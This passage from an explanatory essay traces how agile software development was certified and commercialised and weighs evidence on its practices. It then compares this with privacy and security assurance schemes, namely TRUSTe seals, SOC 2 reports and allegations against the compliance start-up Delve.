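The Project Management Institute (PMI), founded in 1969, certifies project managers and represents their profession, which Schwaber wanted to abolish. It responded to agile by adding agile certification, guidance and tools to what it offered. In the early 2010s it introduced the PMI Agile Certified Practitioner certificate, which now requires at least two years of experience. In 2017 it published the *Agile Practice Guide* with the Agile Alliance. In 2019 it bought Disciplined Agile, a toolkit by Scott Ambler and Mark Lines that helps organisations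 choose among agile and traditional practices.

On 31 December 2024 the Agile Alliance agreed to join PMI, and it now operates as PMI Agile Alliance. Under the terms PMI (2025) announced, the Alliance's managing director and her team moved to PMI, while the members kept an elected board. PMI's chief executive, Pierre Le Manh, said that the Alliance had wanted more global impact and that PMI could provide the resources. The board can still disagree with PMI in public, but PMI employs the people who carry out the board's decisions.

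Agile Alliance's earlier board advised employers never to require a certificate. In July 2026, the second edition of Agile Alliance's *Agile Practice Guide* (2026) was on offer to readers "preparing for certification", among others. PMI's agile certificate comes closer to the earlier board's standard than the ScrumMaster certificate does, because it requires experience. But candidates still earn it by passing an exam, and the board wanted closer scrutiny than that.

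PMI has itself moved towards agile, so calling this a takeover by an old opponent would be too simple. It now tells project managers to master several approaches and combine them. In PMI's *A New Era for Enterprise Agility*, 69% of project professionals at highly agile organisations report using a mixture of methods.

The clearest sign of the new buyer is a second manifesto, the *Manifesto for Enterprise Agility*, which PMI Agile Alliance published in March 2026 as a guide for leaders of whole organisations. Its contributors included many consultants, as well as Jim Highsmith and Jon Kern, who signed the 2001 manifesto. PMI drew on more than 700 survey responses from senior executives, over 30 interviews with senior executives, a survey of about 70 practitioners, and a review of 49 existing manifestos, frameworks and academic sources.

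None of the new manifesto's four values mentions software. They are also easier to agree with than the values of 2001, when many readers objected to ranking working software above documentation. The new manifesto prefers purpose to "over-planning and the illusion of control", and reinvention to "structural inertia". Hardly any executive would defend the illusion of control, so a company can endorse these values without giving anything up.

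*The Manifesto for Enterprise Agility* (Pincot, Russell and Kowalick, 2026) presents the manifesto as an "executive playbook". Russell and Kowalick are partners at Boston Consulting Group. For each value, the article lists what leaders must do and what delivery teams will notice as a result, such as clearer priorities and fewer late changes. People who built software wrote the 2001 manifesto about how they wanted to work, whereas the teams in this article are mostly affected by changes their leaders make.

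### Is agile a management fashion?

In 1996 the management scholar Eric Abrahamson proposed that management techniques come and go like fashions. Managers need to look rational and up to date, and consultants, gurus, business schools and the business press compete to supply techniques that help them do so. Once every company has adopted a technique, it no longer impresses anyone, which creates an opening for the next one. A technique can therefore spread and fade for reasons that have little to do with whether it works.

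If agile is a fashion in this sense, it should have energetic suppliers, an attractive but vague label and uses far outside its original field, and it should eventually fade. *The Evolutionary Trajectory of the Agile Concept* (Madsen, 2020) finds plenty of evidence for all of these except the fading. McKinsey and Deloitte published extensively on agile, and McKinsey explained how to develop agile coaches in-house. The label is attractive because few managers want their company to be slow and rigid, and it is vague enough that people have applied it to marketing, human resources and government.

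Madsen also points out that training in a method creates supporters for it. Someone who has paid for a certificate loses out if the method goes out of fashion, so every graduate has a small stake in keeping it popular. Over two million people have trained in SAFe, so this group is large, although many of them probably took the course because their employer told them to.

Agile management entered the consultancy Bain's list of the 25 most popular management tools in 2017, with 24% of surveyed companies using it. Google searches for agile software development far outnumbered searches for agile management or agile coaching, and Madsen suggests that these broader versions may have been more talked about than used. He concludes that agile was "alive and well", but he defines a fashion only as a concept that quickly wins a large share of public discussion, so agile would count as one however long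 it lasted.

Cram and Newell (2016) studied five organisations in *Mindful revolution or mindless trend?* and found three kinds of adopter. "Crusaders" used only agile, in a pure form, "Tailors" combined it with traditional methods to suit their circumstances, and "Dabblers" added a few agile ceremonies to the way they already worked. Agile was a passing trend in some of the organisations and part of the culture in others. Fashion therefore does not explain every adoption, though five cases are too few to show how common each type is.

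Dabbling is policy-practice decoupling but not hollowing out, because a dabbler never had the working part. Tailors are harder for an outsider to judge, because dabblers and tailors both mix old and new methods, and the outsider has to work out whether anyone chose the mixture for a reason.

Agile differs from a passing fashion in its origins and persistence. Practitioners developed it, and business schools paid little attention until it was popular. It is still in wide use 25 years after the Manifesto. Short cycles also make practical sense in software, because a company can release a change to a website at almost no cost and see within hours how users respond.

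In marketing, agile looks more like a fashion. AgileSherpas (2026), a firm that specialises in agile marketing, found that 25% of the marketers it surveyed used agile and another 25% had used it in the past, so half of those who had tried it had stopped. This finding is more believable because it goes against the firm's commercial interest.

Suppliers are now attaching agile to AI, the next fashion. In June 2026 Scaled Agile launched AI-Native SAFe, with separate AI certificates, and it still sells the older version. Scaled Agile's *New Release* argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from building software to checking that it is safe and valuable. That point is sensible, and it also gives the company something new to sell to two million people who have already taken a course.

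### Fewer agile jobs

In January 2023 the American bank Capital One cut 1,100 technology positions, according to Reuters' *Capital One scraps 1,100 tech positions* (2023). The bank said it would eliminate its "Agile" job family and move the work into existing engineering and product manager roles. It invited the people affected to apply for other jobs.

Capital One's explanation could be true, since teams that have been coached well eventually won't need coaches. The bank may equally have concluded that it was paying 1,100 salaries for very little. *The Future of Agile Roles != The Future of Agility* (2023), by a Scrum trainer with no connection to the bank, takes the first view of such roles in general and argues that a Scrum Master's duties belong with managers and other leaders a company already has. Banks were also cutting staff for other reasons. Banking Dive reported at the time that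 Goldman Sachs might cut up to 3,200 jobs, Morgan Stanley 1,600 and BNY Mellon 1,500.

Later evidence is consistent with this but thin. The staffing firm ProFocus Technology's *Agile Isn't Gone — It's Embedded* reports that titles such as Scrum Master and Agile Coach appear less often in job postings, while product, delivery and engineering managers take on the work. Figures in IT Jobs Watch's *Agile Coaching Job Trends*, which tracks British job advertisements, imply that only about a dozen mentioned agile coaching, so one employer could shift the trend by hiring a few people.

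The wider market for technology jobs shrank too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* reports that vacancies for software developers more than doubled in the boom of 2022, then fell faster than those in any other field. Marketplace (2025) reported that technology postings had mostly stabilised by December 2025, still well below their pre-pandemic level. Some agile jobs would have disappeared in such a market even if employers had been satisfied with their coaches. To tell whether agile fell out of favour, we would need to know whether agile specialists' share of technology jobs fell, which a staffing firm's impressions cannot establish.

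The Scrum Alliance announced in June 2026 that its community had earned more than two million credentials (IT Business Net, *Global Scrum Alliance Community Surpasses 2 Million Credentials Earned*, 2026). That total counts every credential ever earned, so it would keep rising even if sales fell sharply. A month later the Alliance, too, began teaching agile leaders to speak to executives, with a course on connecting delivery to business strategy (IT Business Net, *Scrum Alliance Launches Executive Fluency Program*, 2026).

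Executives report modest progress. In PMI's *Built for Change* (2026), 85% of senior executives call enterprise agility critical or very important, yet 65% say their organisations have implemented it to a limited extent or not at all. PMI's *Closing the Change-Readiness Gap* (2026) reports that only 41% think their operating model lets them move money and people quickly. PMI asked about progress, and an executive who reported little could still be content. PMI also sells help with closing the gap, so it benefits when the gap looks wide. But these executives were judging their own companies, and most had a reason to exaggerate their progress.

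## What agile lost and what the evidence shows

Certificates, frameworks and executive courses made agile a commercial success. Its critics, including several founders, say it meanwhile lost two things that had made it work: the engineering techniques that keep software easy to change, and the team's right to choose how it works. The evidence that the techniques matter is fairly good, but the evidence on how many teams gave them up, and on whether certification was the cause, is much weaker.

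### Sprints without engineering

In *Flaccid Scrum* (2009), Fowler described a story he had heard about quite a few projects. A company wants to use an agile process and picks Scrum. It adopts the practices, and maybe even the principles, but after a while progress slows because the code is a mess.

Suppose a team is building an online shop. In the first sprint, a programmer writes the rule for a 10% student discount into the checkout page. In the third, a colleague needs the same rule for invoices and copies it. By the eighth, the refund page and the phone app have copies too. When the shop raises the discount to 15%, somebody has to find and change every copy. Without automated tests, the team may not notice a missed copy until a customer gets the wrong refund. Refactoring in the third sprint would have merged the first two copies into one rule that the refund page and the phone app could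 also use.

Programmers call this accumulated mess "technical debt" because a team keeps spending time on it, like interest on a loan. If each two-week sprint leaves a mess that takes up half a day of every later sprint, then after ten sprints the team loses five of the ten working days in each sprint, even if it has held every Scrum meeting on time.

Neglecting the techniques also undermines planning in short cycles. Fowler (2018) explains in the keynote talk *The State of Agile Software in 2018* that agile teams try not to build a feature until somebody needs it. They can wait only if refactoring and automated tests keep the code easy to change. A team without these techniques has a sensible reason to design everything at the start, as waterfall teams did.

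Fowler did not put all the blame on Scrum. Its prominent advocates had always told him that a Scrum project needs good technical practices. He also thought that Scrum might turn up in so many failing projects simply because it was popular. If 84% of agile organisations used Scrum in early 2009, according to Schwaber's figures, then about 84 of every 100 messy agile projects would have been Scrum projects even if Scrum did no harm. Showing that Scrum made matters worse would require comparing failure rates between Scrum teams and other agile teams, and Fowler had only heard stories.

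### Research on software delivery

Better evidence on the techniques comes from a series of surveys that Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim worked on from 2013. They described the results in *Accelerate*, which Fowler called his favourite book of 2018. Their research group, DORA, became part of Google Cloud that year.

According to Fowler, the book shows that frequent releases and low defect rates go together, although many people had assumed that a company must choose between releasing software quickly and releasing it safely. This makes sense because frequent releases contain fewer changes, which makes failures easier to trace. When a release with 400 changes fails, any one of them could be the cause, or two in combination, whereas a team that released a single change knows where to look and can quickly undo it.

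Releasing that often by hand would be exhausting and risky. In his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Kim lists the technical practices behind the early results: automated builds, tests and deployment, and monitoring of the software while people use it. Teams also needed a culture of learning and the ability to release their part of a system without waiting for other teams. Much of this list overlaps with Extreme Programming.

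DORA now measures delivery by throughput and instability. Throughput covers how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often the team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. Instability covers how many releases need immediate repair and how many are unplanned responses to an incident. A team could improve its throughput score by releasing carelessly, but its instability score would probably get worse.

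DORA's surveys rely on what people say about their own teams and employers. The 2025 report, as quoted by the technology analyst firm RedMonk (2025), refers to what a person "will report". Good engineers may both write tests and release reliable software, in which case the tests explain only part of the reliability. Google Cloud, which runs DORA, also sells services for automated delivery. Still, the result fits the mechanism Fowler described, and it is based on many more teams than his anecdotes.

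AI coding tools offer more evidence on the question, because they help teams with good and bad engineering alike produce code faster. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in mid-2025 and found that AI use was associated with higher throughput but also more instability. Kim cites a trial at Adidas, which has nearly a thousand developers. Teams that got fast feedback on their changes and could work independently reported productivity gains of 20–30%. Teams with slow feedback, whose software depended closely on the company's central business systems, gained little or nothing. Adidas measured productivity partly by counting code changes, which is a poor guide to value, and it did not assign teams to fast or slow feedback at random. But the difference is what one would expect if the old techniques still matter when AI writes the code.

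### The team's right to choose

Fowler told his 2018 audience that the early agile advocates had most impressed him by realising that people work best when they choose how to work. A team should pick its own process and then keep changing it. He used to quote a saying that anyone doing Extreme Programming the same way as a year ago was no longer doing Extreme Programming. He contrasted this with Frederick Taylor, a late 19th-century American engineer, who wanted separate planners to work out the best way to do each job and workers to follow it.

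The people doing the work are usually the first to notice that a meeting wastes time or that a rule does not fit. If they can change the process, they can fix the problem at their next retrospective, but if head office has set one process for 200 teams, they have to persuade head office. After a few failed attempts they will probably keep holding retrospectives but stop raising problems.

Fowler called the people and firms that push methods onto teams the "Agile Industrial Complex", and said the imposition was "an absolute travesty". He also said, "To be fair, I'm part of it, right?" He was speaking at an agile conference and worked for Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sells its experience with agile. His criticism is more credible because he knew the business well and earned money from it, though his employer also stood to gain if clients came to distrust rival versions of agile.

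His most striking example came from a supposedly agile organisation where about six programmers were writing software for four senior retail planners. The programmers had never spoken to the planners, because the organisation did not allow it. A Scrum product owner carried messages between the two groups, and four people had held that job within a year. Each new one presumably had to learn the planners' work from scratch. Scrum does not require such a ban, but the organisation used a Scrum role to prevent the conversations that agile was supposed to encourage.

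Jeffries says that executives often impose agile on the people below them without knowing what it is, and that programmers suffer for it. But he thinks even half-hearted attempts at agile tend to bring some improvement, as does a sincere attempt at SAFe.

A team's freedom to choose must have limits. *Acrobats and Safety Nets* (2024), a study of large-scale agile development, argues that big projects need both agile and plan-driven practices, and that each makes the other possible. On that view, a fixed release date shared by ten teams is a sensible constraint. Freedom can also conflict with good engineering, since a team might decide to write no tests. Fowler wanted both free choice and technical excellence, but in the talk he did not explain what should happen when a team chooses badly.

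### A survey of 4,013 teams

If enterprise frameworks take freedom away from teams, teams under SAFe should report less autonomy than other teams. They should also do worse if that freedom matters as much as Fowler believes. *Do Agile Scaling Approaches Make A Difference* (Verwijs and Russo, 2023) reports survey data relevant to both predictions. Between September 2021 and September 2023, the survey collected answers from 15,078 members of 4,013 agile teams and from 1,841 stakeholders, such as clients and users, of 529 of those teams.

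Verwijs and Russo grouped the teams by how their organisations coordinated them. Of these, 588 used SAFe. Another 875 used Scrum of Scrums, in which each team sends one member to a joint daily meeting, and 142 used Large-Scale Scrum (LeSS), in which several teams share one product owner and one list of work. Most of the rest had a homegrown approach or none. Members rated statements about their team on a scale from 1 to 7.

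The table gives the share of the variation between teams that each set of factors accounts for statistically.

| Outcome | Rated by | Scaling approach alone | With agile experience and organisation size added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Team | 1.0% | 35.1% |
| Concern for stakeholders | Team | 2.5% | 38.5% |
| Continuous improvement | Team | 1.7% | 47.4% |
| Autonomy | Team | 0.3% | 32.0% |
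| Management support | Team | 2.0% | 29.6% |
| Overall effectiveness | Team | 1.2% | 38.4% |
| Satisfaction with value | Stakeholders | 2.8% | 10.3% |
| Satisfaction with responsiveness | Stakeholders | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Satisfaction with release frequency | Stakeholders | 0.9% | 8.1% |

The scaling approach made almost no difference to any of these outcomes, and Verwijs and Russo conclude that its effects are too small to matter in practice. Organisation size had hardly any effect, so nearly all the increase in the last column comes from experience.

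Because only 15% of teams use SAFe, explained variation can make its effect on autonomy look smaller than it is. A rough conversion of Verwijs and Russo's coefficient puts SAFe teams about 0.2 standard deviations below teams with no scaling approach. At that difference, about 58% of teams with no scaling approach would report more autonomy than the average SAFe team, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Scrum of Scrums, a much lighter method, was associated with a reduction of about 0.15, so coordination of any kind may slightly reduce autonomy. SAFe had no significant effect on overall effectiveness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it does serious damage.

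The link between experience and team effectiveness is large but probably exaggerated. Verwijs and Russo measured experience with a single statement, "I consider this team to be very experienced with Scrum/Agile", and the same people also rated their team's effectiveness. Someone who is proud of a team will tend to rate it highly on both. One standard deviation more experience went with about 0.62 more effectiveness in the members' own ratings. When stakeholders outside the team did the rating, the association remained but was less than half as large, between 0.21 and 0.28.

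Other weaknesses affect the whole study:

- Teams volunteered through a public website, and those that want to examine themselves may be better than average.
- In 59% of the teams only one person answered.
- Teams invited their own stakeholders and could have left out the unhappy ones.
- The stakeholder results for LeSS come from just seven teams.
- The number of members is uncertain, since the paper also gives it as 12,534 and 11,376.
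- Verwijs has a financial interest in The Liberators, an agile consultancy. The paper recommends training and coaching to build experience, although it acknowledges that a survey of this kind cannot establish cause and effect.

The survey provides no evidence for or against certificates. Verwijs and Russo did not compare teams with and without certified members, and a two-day course adds very little experience. Every team in the survey considered itself agile, so the results cannot show whether agile works better than the alternatives.

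One possible reason for the similar results is that it's hard to tell how people work from the name of their framework. Verwijs and Russo have seen teams under SAFe, LeSS, Scrum of Scrums and plain Scrum that were not allowed to deal directly with stakeholders. They have also seen companies announce a "release" after only copying the software to an internal test system, while real users got a new version once a year. If such mismatches between name and practice are common, the survey compares labels more than practices. The survey still matters to a buyer, because SAFe requires extra training and certification and Scrum of Scrums requires neither. A company that expects the same results from both should choose the cheaper one.

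### Did certification do the damage?

Fowler remembers first hearing people complain in about 2005 that agile was losing its way. SAFe did not appear until 2011 or 2012, so it cannot have been the original cause, though it may have made the problem worse. Schwaber taught the first ScrumMaster course in 2002, early enough for its certificate to have been a cause.

Fowler's own explanation in 2006 was "semantic diffusion", which happens when a word with a good definition spreads "in a way that weakens that definition" (quoted in Willison 2025, *Semantic Diffusion*). As in the game of telephone, each person passes on a slightly distorted meaning, so popular words are distorted most because more people pass them on. Fowler later called it "the price of success" in Thoughtworks' *The word that took the tech world by storm*.

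Agile's popularity also made the distortion harder to correct. One of Fowler's colleagues recalled that in the early days clients objected to agile from the start, and what it involved came out in the argument. By 2018, clients said they were already doing agile, and the consultants found out only later how different the clients' version was.

Terms that nobody certifies have lost their meaning too. In December 2006, van Gurp added "software architecture" to Fowler's examples of agile and "Web 2.0". Soon after the term was coined in 1992, every self-respecting software firm claimed to have one. "Vibe coding" changed even faster. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined it in February 2025 for writing code with a language model and not reviewing it. By late March, before anyone had had time to build a certification business around the term, Willison was complaining that people used it for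 any code that a model had helped to write.

DevOps would be the closest comparison. In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility and automate releases. It became popular among many of the same companies as agile. Several organisations sell DevOps certificates, but no certificate has dominated the field as the ScrumMaster certificate dominated Scrum. The developer blog freek.dev lists DevOps alongside agile as a term that people no longer use as originally intended. This is a passing remark, so it adds only a little to the case that a practice can lose its meaning without a dominant certifier.

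Robert Martin ("Uncle Bob"), who signed the Manifesto, blamed the programmers. In *Dirty Rotten ScrumDrels* (2008) he agreed that the ScrumMaster certificate proved little except that somebody had paid for a two-day course. But he thought Scrum and its certificates were never responsible for turning people into engineers, and that programmers who wrote no tests had only their own laziness to blame. Technical debt existed long before Scrum, and a team could do Extreme Programming badly too, for example by practising test-driven development only superficially.

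Programmers were presumably no lazier in 2008 than in 1999, so laziness cannot explain a decline. Martin's argument is stronger as a claim that there was little decline. If messy code has always been normal, then most Scrum teams never had good engineering to lose, and the certificate made them neither better nor worse. That would be what Cram and Newell call dabbling, rather than hollowing out.

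Ten years later Martin gave a different account. In a dialogue for the software firm 8th Light, he wrote that the agile movement had become so busy with conferences and with certifying Scrum Masters and project managers that it abandoned the programmers. As evidence he pointed to Fowler's 2018 audience, in which only a few people had raised their hands to say they were software developers. But one conference in Melbourne is a small sample, and programmers may have preferred events about programming.

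Both of Martin's accounts could be partly true. Programmers are responsible for writing tests, and they are more likely to write them if their bosses have learned that tests matter. Certification probably affected what bosses learned. Its courses reached far more ScrumMasters than developers and could leave a manager believing that the company had adopted agile. Thoughtworks reports that Fowler similarly objected to vendors promising that a training course would make a company agile. In that account, the bigger problem is that organisations decide a course is all they need.

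Certification may also have done harm indirectly, by making agile popular enough for semantic diffusion to set in. Or it may have slowed the term's recovery, since an industry that earns money from a loose definition has little reason to tighten it. According to *Semantic Diffusion* (2026), Fowler was optimistic in 2006 because "object-oriented" and "patterns" had gone through semantic diffusion and recovered, but twelve years later he was still fighting over the meaning of "agile". He offers another explanation, that agile requires people to change how they work, which is harder than adopting a technical idea such as object orientation.

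Agile could therefore have lost its meaning without certification, and nobody has shown how much certification contributed. A fair test would compare the code and user contact of similar teams before and after some of them sent people on a certification course. Neither Schwaber's figures nor the survey by Verwijs and Russo provides such a comparison.

### Craftsmanship and "Detecting Agile BS"

Some programmers tried to preserve agile's engineering side under a new name, software craftsmanship. Fowler considered this a tragedy because agile was meant to bring programmers and business people together, and the new movement gave programmers a place to get away from everyone else. Martin replied in the 8th Light dialogue that craftsmanship continued agile's original goals and that the project managers were the ones who had left. He added that anyone who proposed a two-day course to certify craftsmanship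 "would be laughed out of the room".

Martin did not want an organisation to promote craftsmanship, because he thought the idea robust enough to spread without one. Having no organisation removes the temptation to sell easy certificates, but it also leaves nobody able to object when a careless firm advertises its craftsmanship. Agile was in the same position after 2001. Fowler preferred to keep the word "agile" and continue explaining what it meant, because he expected the same thing to happen to any replacement. In 2009 he had already predicted trouble for "lean", then the next popular idea.

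The US Department of Defense had once written the single-pass waterfall into its standards, but by 2018 nearly all its software projects were labelled agile. That October, the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group led by former Google head Eric Schmidt, presented a draft guide for the department's buyers, *Detecting Agile BS* (2018), at a public meeting (FedScoop, 2018).

The first warning sign on the board's list is that nobody on the development team talks with users and watches them use the software. The office that manages the programme does not count as a user, and neither does the commanding officer, "unless she uses the code". Other signs are that meeting the written requirements matters more than getting something useful into the field, and that people do by hand what they could automate, such as testing. The guide also lists questions for buyers to ask and, for some of them,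 examples of wrong answers.

| Whom to ask | Question | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | How do you test your code? | "we have a testing organization" |
| Managers | How many programmers work in the organisation that owns the budget? | "zero" |
| Managers | What did you learn in your last three sprints, and what did you do about it? | "we are waiting to get approval from management" |
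| Managers | Which users do you deliver to each sprint, and can we talk to them? | "we don't directly deploy our code to users" |

These questions cover both losses that critics describe. The board asks about automated testing and whether teams have the power to change their process and to change the requirements after hearing from users. None of the questions is about certificates, so a contractor with fifty certified ScrumMasters would still fail if its programmers had never met a user.

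The wrong answers are published, so a contractor could coach its team to avoid them. The board also suggests asking users when the developers last sat with them and how long a requested feature takes to appear. Those answers are harder to rehearse, because a contractor has less control over what soldiers say than over what its own staff say. The buyer also controls the money, so a bad answer can have consequences, unlike an advertisement in which a company calls itself agile. However, an official who has already praised a project may prefer not to ask.

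### What survived

Agile's short cycles have survived. In the mid-2000s, one of Fowler's clients asked him not to mention agile. Kim recalls that just over a decade before 2025, releasing software was so dangerous that companies did it only once a year. Amazon was already making 136,000 releases a day in 2015. Few companies come near that number, but frequent releases are now ordinary.

Automated testing has become routine in much of the industry. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) draws on more than 28 million automated runs from thousands of teams. Each run builds, tests or releases software. Powell and Schmitt work for CircleCI, which sells such automation. Their data cover only teams that already automate, so they can't be used to estimate how many teams do not. The number of runs also doesn't measure how good the tests are. But Extreme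 Programming's idea of continually merging and testing code is no longer a fringe habit.

This is compatible with the critics' complaint. Suppose 1,000 teams called themselves agile early on and 80% of them had good automated tests. If 100,000 teams later use the name and 40% have good tests, the share has halved, but the number has risen from 800 to 40,000. The average agile team would look worse to an early adopter, even though programmers as a whole are better off. Nobody has the real figures, but the example shows how the founders' disappointment and agile's practical success could both be genuine.

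Many of agile's engineering practices also spread under other names, such as continuous delivery and DevOps. Companies like CircleCI profit from them, so a practice can keep its substance even when there is commercial interest in it. Customers who buy automated testing can see within minutes whether a change passed, and will eventually notice if the tests miss faults, but there is no comparable way to tell whether a ScrumMaster course worked.

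## Privacy and security seals: TRUSTe and SOC 2

A ScrumMaster certificate describes a person, but most AI assurance concerns a company or its systems. Privacy seals for websites and security reports on software firms are closer comparisons, because organisations obtain and pay for them. Researchers can also test websites from outside to see whether certified ones behave better than the rest, a comparison nobody seems to have made for ScrumMasters.

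### Half a million websites

In the late 1990s, people who gave an unfamiliar website their email address had no easy way to know whether the site's owner would sell the address. TRUSTe, then a non-profit, offered sites a seal to display beside their registration forms and checkouts. Its early members were reputable companies that preferred a private scheme to regulation. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive rules.

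In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with the TRUSTe seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. He compared the two groups among about half a million of the most popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites much as a customer would. The software entered a new email address into every form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman classed sites that failed these tests as untrustworthy. He ran the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau.

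| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to fail as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman counted only sites with downloads or email forms, which have more ways to fail. One seal-holder, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that reinstalled itself disguised as a printer driver. Another, Maxmoolah, asked for an email address, and an address entered there received 485 messages a week.

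Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A bigger limitation is that SiteAdvisor tested for practices TRUSTe never prohibited. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal, so many of the 50 may have followed TRUSTe's rules. The study is good evidence about what visitors could infer from the seal, but weaker evidence about whether TRUSTe enforced its own standard.

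TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because if the required change is a clearer privacy policy, a spammer can make it and keep spamming.

### Why a lax seal attracts the wrong sites

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, a problem familiar from insurance, where the people most eager to buy are often the most likely to claim. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous retailer might gain only $2,000 from it, because shoppers already trust the retailer. An unknown site that makes its money by selling addresses might gain $20,000 from visitors who would otherwise have left. If both can get the seal, only the second has a reason to buy it. In Spence's model, a certificate works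 because good candidates can get it more easily than bad ones. Here the price is the same for everyone and bad sites gain more, so they are more likely to buy the seal.

By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman found TRUSTe seals on 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites, or about 17 in 10,000, and on 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy sites, or about 38 in 10,000. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal, although nearly 95% of the sealed sites were trustworthy.

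A strict check would keep untrustworthy sites out, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves and had little financial reason to do more. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* points out that tough rules are unlikely when a certifier earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a refusal. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

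Sites with the seal became less trustworthy as a group over time. By Edelman's measure, none of the 61 sites with a TRUSTe seal in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% above because it includes less popular sites.) He had no test results from the 1990s, so he assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. He attributes the trend to visitors learning slowly. They had seen the seal on respectable sites, so later applicants could profit from that reputation until visitors noticed the change.

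TRUSTe may never have had a check that worked, though its history looks like that of a check that weakened over time. At first it required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said. The early seal was probably reliable because trustworthy sites applied for it, and less trustworthy sites began applying once the seal became valuable to them.

BBBOnLine was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its 287 sites are too few to establish that they were better than average, but they show no sign of TRUSTe's problem. But the seal did badly as a product. It had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman checked, and the Bureau later closed it to new applicants. The Bureau's other, less strict seal had about 50,000 members, which Edelman found somewhat less trustworthy.

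### The missing annual checks

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In November 2014 the FTC (2014) alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008. According to the complaint, it had given clients wording for their privacy policies that called it a non-profit, and it did not make them correct those policies after the change.

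TRUSTe settled, so no court ruled on the charges. It paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check, while its certificates cost up to $7,999 a year at the time of Edelman's study. The final order that the FTC (2015) approved probably mattered more than the payment. It prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies and requires it to keep detailed records of its work on children's privacy for ten years. Each violation could cost up to $16,000.

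The alleged lapses lasted about seven years. A visitor who saw the seal could not tell whether anyone had rechecked the site that year, and the company displaying it had little reason to complain if no one had.

### What a SOC 2 report attests

Business customers face a similar problem when they hand their data to a supplier, such as a cloud provider or payroll processor. In the United States, they usually ask for a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) established in 2011. An accountant examines the supplier's controls over customer data, according to the institute's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy (2026). Newer schemes have copied the format, including AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

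In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its own system and lists its controls, such as closing a departing employee's accounts within one day. The auditor decides how to test each control against the AICPA's criteria, records the results and gives an overall opinion. Every audit covers security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional.

A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For the rule about closing departing employees' accounts, the auditor might read the procedure and confirm that somebody is responsible for it. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. The auditor might pick 25 people who left and look up when each account was closed. If four stayed open for a week, the report should mention it. Type II is therefore much better evidence, but only if the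 auditor does look up the accounts.

A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion with supporting detail. The Journal of Accountancy's *The Risks of Quick-Turn SOC Engagements and What CPAs Should Know* (2026) notes that the AICPA insists it is not a certification. Two companies with clean reports may have quite different controls, but buyers often treat the report as a certificate and ask only whether a supplier has one.

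The supplier hires and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. Field experiments have found that changing who pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports. Software vendors help suppliers collect evidence for the audit and often introduce them to an auditor, who may then also depend on the vendor for business. In February 2026, *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reported warnings from accountants that offers of faster, cheaper reports were putting the service's credibility at risk.

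A careful buyer could punish bad auditors by refusing their reports, but a purchasing manager with 300 suppliers and a 60-page report from each would have 18,000 pages to read. Having the reports on file may be enough to satisfy the manager's boss. One anonymous seller recalls that quite a few large customers never looked at its report and "just tick some internal box and move on". Other customers asked for proof, and the seller lost deals. Nobody has measured how common each reaction is. *The Delve Scandal*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, reminds companies that they must interpret SOC 2 reports as well as collect them.

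### The allegations against Delve

That seller was a customer of Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 that promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 in days. Delve was backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025. In December 2025 somebody emailed hundreds of its customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports was open to the public. A group of customers analysed the documents in an anonymous post in March 2026. The post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleges that Delve fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that the audit firms merely signed them.

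DeepDelver found one odd sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports, and another sentence with a grammatical mistake in 492. News coverage often repeats a broader claim, that 493 of the reports were "nearly identical", as the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights put it. The shared sentences prove that the reports came from a template, which is not necessarily improper, since many companies have similar controls.

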